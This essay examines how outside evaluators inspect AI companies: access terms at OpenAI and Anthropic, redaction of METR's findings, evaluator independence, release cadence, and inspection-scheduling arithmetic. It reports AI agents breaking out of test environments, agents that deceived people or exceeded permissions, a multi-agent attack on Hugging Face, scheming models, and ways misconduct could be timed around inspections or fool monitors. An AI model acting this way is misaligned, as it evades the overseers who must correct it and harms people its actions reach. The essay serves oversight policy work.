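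Even when evaluators work inside a company, it can still learn in advance what they plan to examine. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, so OpenAI learns from each request what the evaluators want to look at next. Company staff would also learn this if they watched the evaluators work, an arrangement that Reuters reported was under discussion in October. Transluce's published terms don't mention observers. Under those terms, Transluce can publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

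### Talking to employees

OpenAI's terms differ most from an employee's ordinary working life in their limits on conversations with staff. Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees with something awkward to report would probably hesitate to contact them.

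Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can search the logs for the gap and report it if it finds one. If the logs are missing, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule helps keep Apollo from publishing rumours, which are often wrong and hard to retract, but it works badly when the missing record is itself the problem.

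Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. The August investigation supports this view, since someone who had worked on OpenAI's search for transcripts might have told the investigators on the first day that many were missing.

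### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's critics compare these terms with what Altman had promised. Transluce's statement that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee supports their criticism. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but sees it as a retreat because OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside testing needs access equivalent to an employee's. Two months later, Apollo accepted what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as "scoped rules of access".

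OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, wrote that assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

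Both sides describe the same terms fairly accurately. The assessors will see raw chains of thought, unreleased models and training records, much more than outside testers of OpenAI's models got in 2025. But four separate teams with narrow assignments are not equivalent to one team that can follow a problem across the company as freely as an employee could. The agreements probably satisfy the accord but fall short of the September pledge. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start cautiously, but there were no standards when Altman made the pledge either.

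### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first substantial result of this kind of access, came out on November 5. It examined how much AI was speeding up AI development at the company. This matters for safety because a company whose models do much of its research could advance faster than anyone can check its work.

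METR (2026) had already examined a narrower version of this question from outside the company. In May, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that rated the danger of automated research as very low, working mainly from the report and some non-public material. It found that the report's survey of employees had too few respondents and loosely worded questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR considered the report's case inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. A careful reader with the right documents can therefore find real faults without working inside the company, but METR couldn't use the documents to replace the weak survey with better measurements.

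For the November assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half METR staff worked full-time at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is around 140 person-days, compared with 18 on site for the three investigators at OpenAI. The METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR in October, after nine of the eleven weeks had passed, so the assessment mostly shows what a long, well-supplied investigation can do. It is too early to judge employee-like access by its results.

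Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other reasonable choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

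METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this guess substantially uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which, on average, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run.

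Inside access changed the answer in two ways. First, METR could place Anthropic's unreleased models on the same timeline as its public ones, dating each by the day it became available to most employees. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that much harder to believe. Second, METR read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that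 one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was not false, but its readers would hardly have guessed how close the company was to that factor of 2.

METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider with only public information can't check a company's judgement about its own threshold.

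### When the evaluator can enter but the evidence can't leave

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both documents. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

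METR's one protection was the right to say whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR's statement was much less reassuring than the one the August investigators made under a similar right, but readers at least knew the limits on what METR could disclose.

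Limits on publication can therefore keep facts from the public much as limits on entry used to. If a company admits evaluators but redacts the evidence, they are the only outsiders who learn the facts. Anthropic's openness was still useful, since METR could correct the company's public account with its own estimate. But nobody else can check how METR weighed the redacted evidence, much of which METR acknowledged had several plausible interpretations. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

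How much redaction matters depends on how far readers trust the evaluator. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the evaluator would rate 90% of safe models low-risk but also 30% of dangerous ones, through error or leniency. After a low-risk verdict, the reader should still put the chance of danger at about 8%. If the evidence were public, other experts might catch most of the mistakes and bring the 30% down to 10%, in which case the same verdict would leave a chance of about 3%. Redaction and doubts about the evaluator's independence make each other worse, because published evidence lets people trust a conclusion without trusting its author.

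Masking solves a similar problem for arms inspectors by letting them count warheads without seeing their design. Information about research speed is harder to separate, because the facts that explain why a company is accelerating are useful both to anyone judging the danger and to a rival that wants to accelerate. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap had led to arguments and redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, and partly a safety reason on Amodei's view of the race, but a company would also give it if it were hiding something embarrassing.

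Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but their terms bar them from publishing any results about such models. If Transluce found another internal prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, its public report could not describe the finding.

Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes directly to that committee. This is better than redaction alone because someone with authority over the company sees everything. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's own structure. A regulator bound to secrecy could receive the full version instead, as bank examiners already see confidential information. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorses the idea. A subpoena might work once,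 but a standing duty to file the complete report somewhere outside the company would probably be more useful.

### Who picks the evaluator, and who can send them away

So far the companies have chosen their evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a company can also get rid of a troublesome evaluator without rejecting anyone, by letting a six-week pilot end and declining to host another. Hosting several evaluators at once, as the Forum asked, makes this harder, because a team that is lenient with the company may stand out from the others. It would be better still if someone other than the company chose the evaluators. Britain's financial regulator can appoint reviewers and make firms pay for them, and the European Commission can appoint experts to examine a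 model.

Gyges criticised METR more sharply in September, before either agreement, arguing that it has too few staff to check a company like Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

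The point about authority seems correct to me, and Amodei's comparison with banking fails on this point. A bank can't end its supervisors' access, but an invitation doesn't stop an AI company from ending its evaluators' access. Money is less of a problem than it looks. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though both companies cover computing costs. An embedded evaluator depends on the access itself, which it may come to need to keep its staff, funders and reputation.

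METR's record so far is mildly reassuring. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and said in November that a warning threshold had plausibly been passed. The finding about acceleration is a weaker sign of independence because Amodei had been warning about the same thing since September. A finding that delayed a profitable release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

Social ties are harder to deal with, because the people who understand these models best have mostly worked with the people who build them. Resident bank examiners also risk adopting their hosts' point of view, and the usual remedy is to rotate them. Rotation has a drawback here, because a new team has to learn a company's tools from the beginning, and METR needed eleven weeks for one question.

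The companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. One measure under discussion in October would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is reasonable for individuals and places little burden on them, and OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. But applying the measure to whole organisations would have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. That would be a loss, because an evaluator who has seen two companies can tell which practices are normal and which are peculiar to one.

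Evaluators are also scarce. If the six large companies that signed the EU's code of practice each hosted three teams of six, they would need 108 evaluators, all able to understand unreleased models and willing to forgo the pay those companies offer. Accenture could supply many staff, but it sells AI services, so its independence would also need monitoring. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would also ease the shortage, since a specialist could design one and less specialised colleagues could rerun it on each new version of a model.

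## How often a changing AI system must be examined

A repeatable test is useful only if someone can finish it before the next version is released. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on September 3. GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed on September 22, GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. These five release dates are 27 days apart on average, and an evaluation of 20 business days takes 28 calendar days.

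Anthropic released new Claude models on 11 dates between February 2025 and May 2026, about 46 days apart on average. Some of these models were different sizes rather than replacements for earlier ones, so the table tracks each model line separately. Most of the gaps are well below the 110 days that Gomez and colleagues reported in 2025.

| Model | Released | Days until its successor | Share of that time a 28-day evaluation takes, if it starts at release |
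|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | 75 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 111 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 73 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 70 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 42 | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 77 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | 56 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22, 2026 | 7 | All of it |

Smaller changes are harder to count because companies don't announce all of them. AISI lists some that could justify a new test, such as connecting a model to web search, letting it take in longer documents or training it further for a particular field. Any of these can affect what a model does, even if its name stays the same.

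There are also few dates for how long companies use models before release. The best-known case is GPT-4, which OpenAI used for six months before releasing it. OpenAI was already working on Astra in July 2026, since it paused some Astra training after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated two days before the release, updates an earlier assessment of the model's hacking ability. Apollo Research expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside companies, because using them to automate its own research gives a company an advantage its rivals can't see.

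### Results that arrive late

If a company replaces a model after 60 days, a 28-day evaluation that starts at release leaves customers without results for the first 47% of the model's life. At the pace of GPT-6 Sol, the results would come three weeks after the successor's release.

Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show the same problem. METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on March 12, 35 days after the model's release, and Opus 4.7 came out 35 days after that. METR did not finish reviewing the section on automated research until May 8. According to a footnote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), neither Anthropic's report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had given to selected companies a month earlier.

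Late results still have some value. Anthropic was offering Opus 4.1 nine months after its release, so a finding about an old model can matter to customers who stay with it. The finding is also some evidence about the next version, which is usually built with similar methods. Bank examination ratings stopped improving forecasts after 6 to 12 quarters in most cases, but nobody seems to have measured how long AI test results remain useful for prediction. Evaluators could do this by running the same tests on several successive versions and checking how well each result predicts the next.

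Some evaluators avoid the delay by starting before release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates its assessment of GPT-5.5 to April 23, the day the model came out. METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on September 22, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

### Testing the finished model

Even a test that ends on release day may come too late. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had already said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." A model used inside a company could start running copies of itself without permission, or tamper with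 the training of its successor, long before any outsider tests it. The danger also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everything its agents do and how staff respond to an alarm. The finished model may also recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 5, 2026) explains why an unfinished model might reveal more than a finished one. It focuses on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. A scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses its moments well and evaluators can't understand its reasoning. A half-trained model may still choose badly, or still write out its reasoning legibly. Later training could remove these signs without removing the goal.

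Developers might accidentally make it hard to tell whether a model has improved or only sounds better. Suppose they notice alarming passages in its chain of thought and add training examples with more pleasant reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but enough of them would have this effect. Apollo therefore wants companies to record each such decision and what prompted it, and to share the record with outsiders. Evaluators would also test intermediate checkpoints and, once they had earned enough trust, examine the training data.

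The simplest version needs very little access. An evaluator sends the company a fixed set of tests, and the company runs them on each checkpoint and returns the transcripts. Because this happens during training, Apollo doesn't expect it to delay releases. However, the company would see the tests and could train on them, so the evaluator would have to withhold some of them.

Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training. It also has an interest in the answer, because it plans to carry out these assessments itself. Its point about timing still seems right to me, since the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release.

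But earlier access alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's own staff had it. According to Axios, they had seen agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May. An inspector who visited at the end of each month and asked for a list of such breakouts would have had two chances to hear about them before the attack began. The inspector would have needed only the right to ask and a truthful answer, without access to the model's weights.

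### The odds of catching a short episode

The main attack on Hugging Face lasted about five days, and OpenAI's decisive alert came 11 days after the agents set up their message board. AISI's agents were active for about three days before anyone stopped them. Such episodes can also end without intervention. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) points out that the agents had mostly stopped by the time they lost access to Hugging Face. An inspector who arrives after an episode has ended has only the records to examine.

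A simple calculation, which does not come from any published study, shows how much those records matter. Suppose inspections come every *T* days, an episode lasts *d* days, and its records survive for *R* days after it ends. The episode starts on a random day. An inspector who arrives during the episode, or while the records still exist, recognises it with probability *q*. The chance of detection is then

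*q* × min(1, (*d* + *R*)/*T*)

because the episode can be found on *d* + *R* days, and a visit falls on one day in every *T*. (If the records outlast two or more visits, the inspector gets further chances and the true figure is higher, unless *q* is already 1.)

Inspectors can instead visit at random, with an equal chance of a visit each day and the same average rate. The chance of detection is then 1 − e^(−*q*(*d* + *R*)/*T*). The table compares the two approaches for a five-day episode, an average of one visit every 90 days, and an inspector who always recognises misconduct.

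| Records survive for | Visits every 90 days | Visits at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 6% | 5% |
| 30 days | 39% | 32% |
| 85 days | 100% | 63% |
| 180 days | 100% | 87% |

Random visits do worse here because they sometimes bunch together. Inspectors who visit twice in the same fortnight see mostly the same records, and other records expire during the long gaps between visits.

That comparison assumes the episode's timing is unrelated to the inspection schedule. Someone who knows the dates can begin just after the inspector leaves. If records last 30 days, the evidence is gone by day 35, well before the next visit on day 90, and the chance of detection falls from 39% to zero. Random visits still detect 32% of episodes, so they are better if more than about one offender in six plans around the schedule. The offender could be a manager at the company, or possibly an AI agent that can read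 staff messages about the coming visit.

Surprise visits have no advantage over announced ones if logs are kept for longer than the gap between visits, nobody tampers with them, and the inspector can find the relevant episode in them.

### Keeping records for longer

Longer retention can replace many visits. The next table gives the number of evenly spaced inspections needed each year for a 90% chance of catching a five-day episode. It again assumes that the inspector misses nothing and that the offender does not time the episode around inspections.

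| Records survive for | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 66 |
| 30 days | 9.4 |
| 85 days | 3.7 |
| 180 days | 1.8 |

No company would accept 66 visits a year, but storing transcripts is cheap. A token takes about four bytes, so the 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI investigation, averaging 5 million tokens each, would fill about 26 gigabytes, which would fit on many phones. A company whose agents produced a trillion tokens a day would need about 360 terabytes to keep 90 days of transcripts. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storage would cost $7,200 a month.

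The larger drawbacks are the risks to customers' privacy and to security, since a rival might steal the stored chains of thought. Transcripts of a company's own agents raise fewer privacy problems, and release-day tests miss those agents. A rule could therefore require companies to keep internal agents' transcripts for a long period and customers' transcripts for a shorter one.

Someone also has to search the records. Reading a year's logs takes the same computing power whether the inspector visits four times or twelve, so a quota on visits doesn't reduce it. A tight rate limit could leave the inspector with 90 days of logs but only enough capacity to read ten days' worth, which would undo most of the benefit of keeping the logs.

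Ensuring that records are truthful and strictly read is a harder problem. Falsified transcripts and lenient AI readers reduce *q*, the chance that the inspector recognises an episode in the records, and the investigators found both at OpenAI. If the inspector recognises only half of the episodes, then with quarterly visits and 85 days of records they will catch 50% of episodes instead of 100%. A log that the agents can't edit, stored on computers they can't reach, would help more than keeping records for another year.

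Records also cannot stop an episode that is under way. With visits every 90 days, an inspector who never misses anything would learn of an episode 45 days after it began, on average. That may be soon enough to punish a company that hid something or to correct the next training run, but it is much too late to stop an attack that lasts five days. If the reasoning behind nuclear inspectors' deadlines is applied here, an agent that can break into another company within days needs something that checks it at least daily.

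### A review of four companies in early 2026

Some faults last much longer than five days. METR announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it would assess whole companies at intervals, instead of one model at a time. Its first Frontier Risk Report covers February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR also wrote a private report for each company, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised it.

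METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. METR also collected incidents from public documents and the companies' private reports. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. Current models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very difficult to do what the researcher did.

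METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. It judged that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it.

The report came out on May 19, seven weeks after the end of the period it covers. By then Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. METR may already have tested some of these models while they were still internal, which would be an advantage of inspecting models inside the companies. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 nine days after the report.

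The main findings went out of date more slowly than the list of models did. The OpenAI agents that set up their message board fifty days after publication were stuck on hard tasks, and OpenAI traced their attack within two days of starting to investigate. Both facts fit what METR had found in the spring. A review every few months can't catch a particular five-day episode, but it can reveal the underlying tendency, which in this case had probably existed since at least February.

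Still, the review did not prevent the attack. METR could publish a warning but could not make OpenAI improve its test environments. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had a list of findings before the bank failed, and had much more power to require changes.

METR considers this kind of periodic review much more promising for judging the risk of misaligned AI than a separate assessment at each release. I agree when it comes to tendencies, monitoring and company procedures. But a dangerous new ability could appear between reviews, so testing can't rely on a fixed schedule alone.

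### Four ways to schedule inspections

The choice is between fixed dates, random dates, visits that follow an event, and constant monitoring. Each of them suits different faults.

| Schedule | What it catches best | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates, such as every quarter | Lasting tendencies, weak procedures, anything in logs that outlast the gap | Short episodes that leave no records, and conduct timed around visits | Preparation by staff before each visit |
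| Random dates | Safeguards that staff switch off between visits, and conduct timed around a calendar | Short episodes that leave no records | Evaluators on call, and disruption at bad moments |
| After an event, such as a release, a training run or an incident | Faults that a change has introduced | Slow drift, and incidents nobody has noticed | Grows with the number of events |
| Constant monitoring with stored logs | Short episodes, while they are happening | Misbehaviour that the monitor can't recognise or doesn't cover | Computing power, false alarms and secure storage |

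Visits on fixed dates are the easiest to staff. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic audit, four a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. Random visits at the same average rate should cost only a little more, but with an average gap of 90 days, any given half-year has a 13% chance of no visit. An agency could prevent that by choosing one random day in each quarter, but after each visit the company would know that no other would come until the next quarter began. Quotas have the same weakness in the theoretical models.

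Inspecting after an event makes the most sense when changes cause the faults. AISI's suggested triggers include a model beating the best previous results during training and a significant change to the system after release. They also include outside developments, such as new software that lets existing models do more. Tests tied to releases would miss these developments, because nothing at the company has changed.

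It is hard to decide which events should trigger an examination. At OpenAI's pace between July and October 2026, a basic audit after every release would mean about 13 audits a year, at a cost of $4 million to $8 million. OpenAI could afford that, but the audits would overlap, and trained evaluators are scarce. A short set of repeatable tests could follow every release, with a full evaluation only when the scores change sharply or the company starts a major new training run. The company shouldn't decide alone whether the scores have changed enough. Incidents are a less reliable trigger because someone has to notice them first, and on July 18 there was still no OpenAI incident for an inspector to respond to.

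Only monitoring works quickly enough to interrupt a short episode. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026) describes AI monitors, built from the developers' internal models, as the main oversight of agents that work inside AI companies. If a monitor costs a tenth as much per token as the agents and reads everything they do, it adds about 10% to the computing bill. People also have to check the alarms. With a million agent runs a day and one false alarm per 1,000 runs, they would have 1,000 false alarms to check each day. At five minutes each, that is full-time work for about ten people.

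A monitor is more likely to catch a member of a large group of agents than an agent acting alone. If it had a 1% chance of noticing each attacker, it would miss a single careful agent 99% of the time, but it would notice at least one of 700 attackers 99.9% of the time if the chances were independent. They may be far from independent, though, because a trick that fools the monitor once will probably fool it again, and agents with a shared message board can pass the trick on.

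Monitoring still needs inspectors, who would spend their visits testing what the monitors miss. A METR researcher did this at Anthropic by impersonating a rogue AI. An inspector could do it regularly by planting 50 harmless imitations of misconduct on random dates over a quarter, without telling the staff who answer the alarms. If the staff caught 45, the inspector could estimate the detection rate at 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The result would apply only to the kinds of misconduct the inspector had thought to imitate, and the inspector would have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the monitor or the agents it watches.
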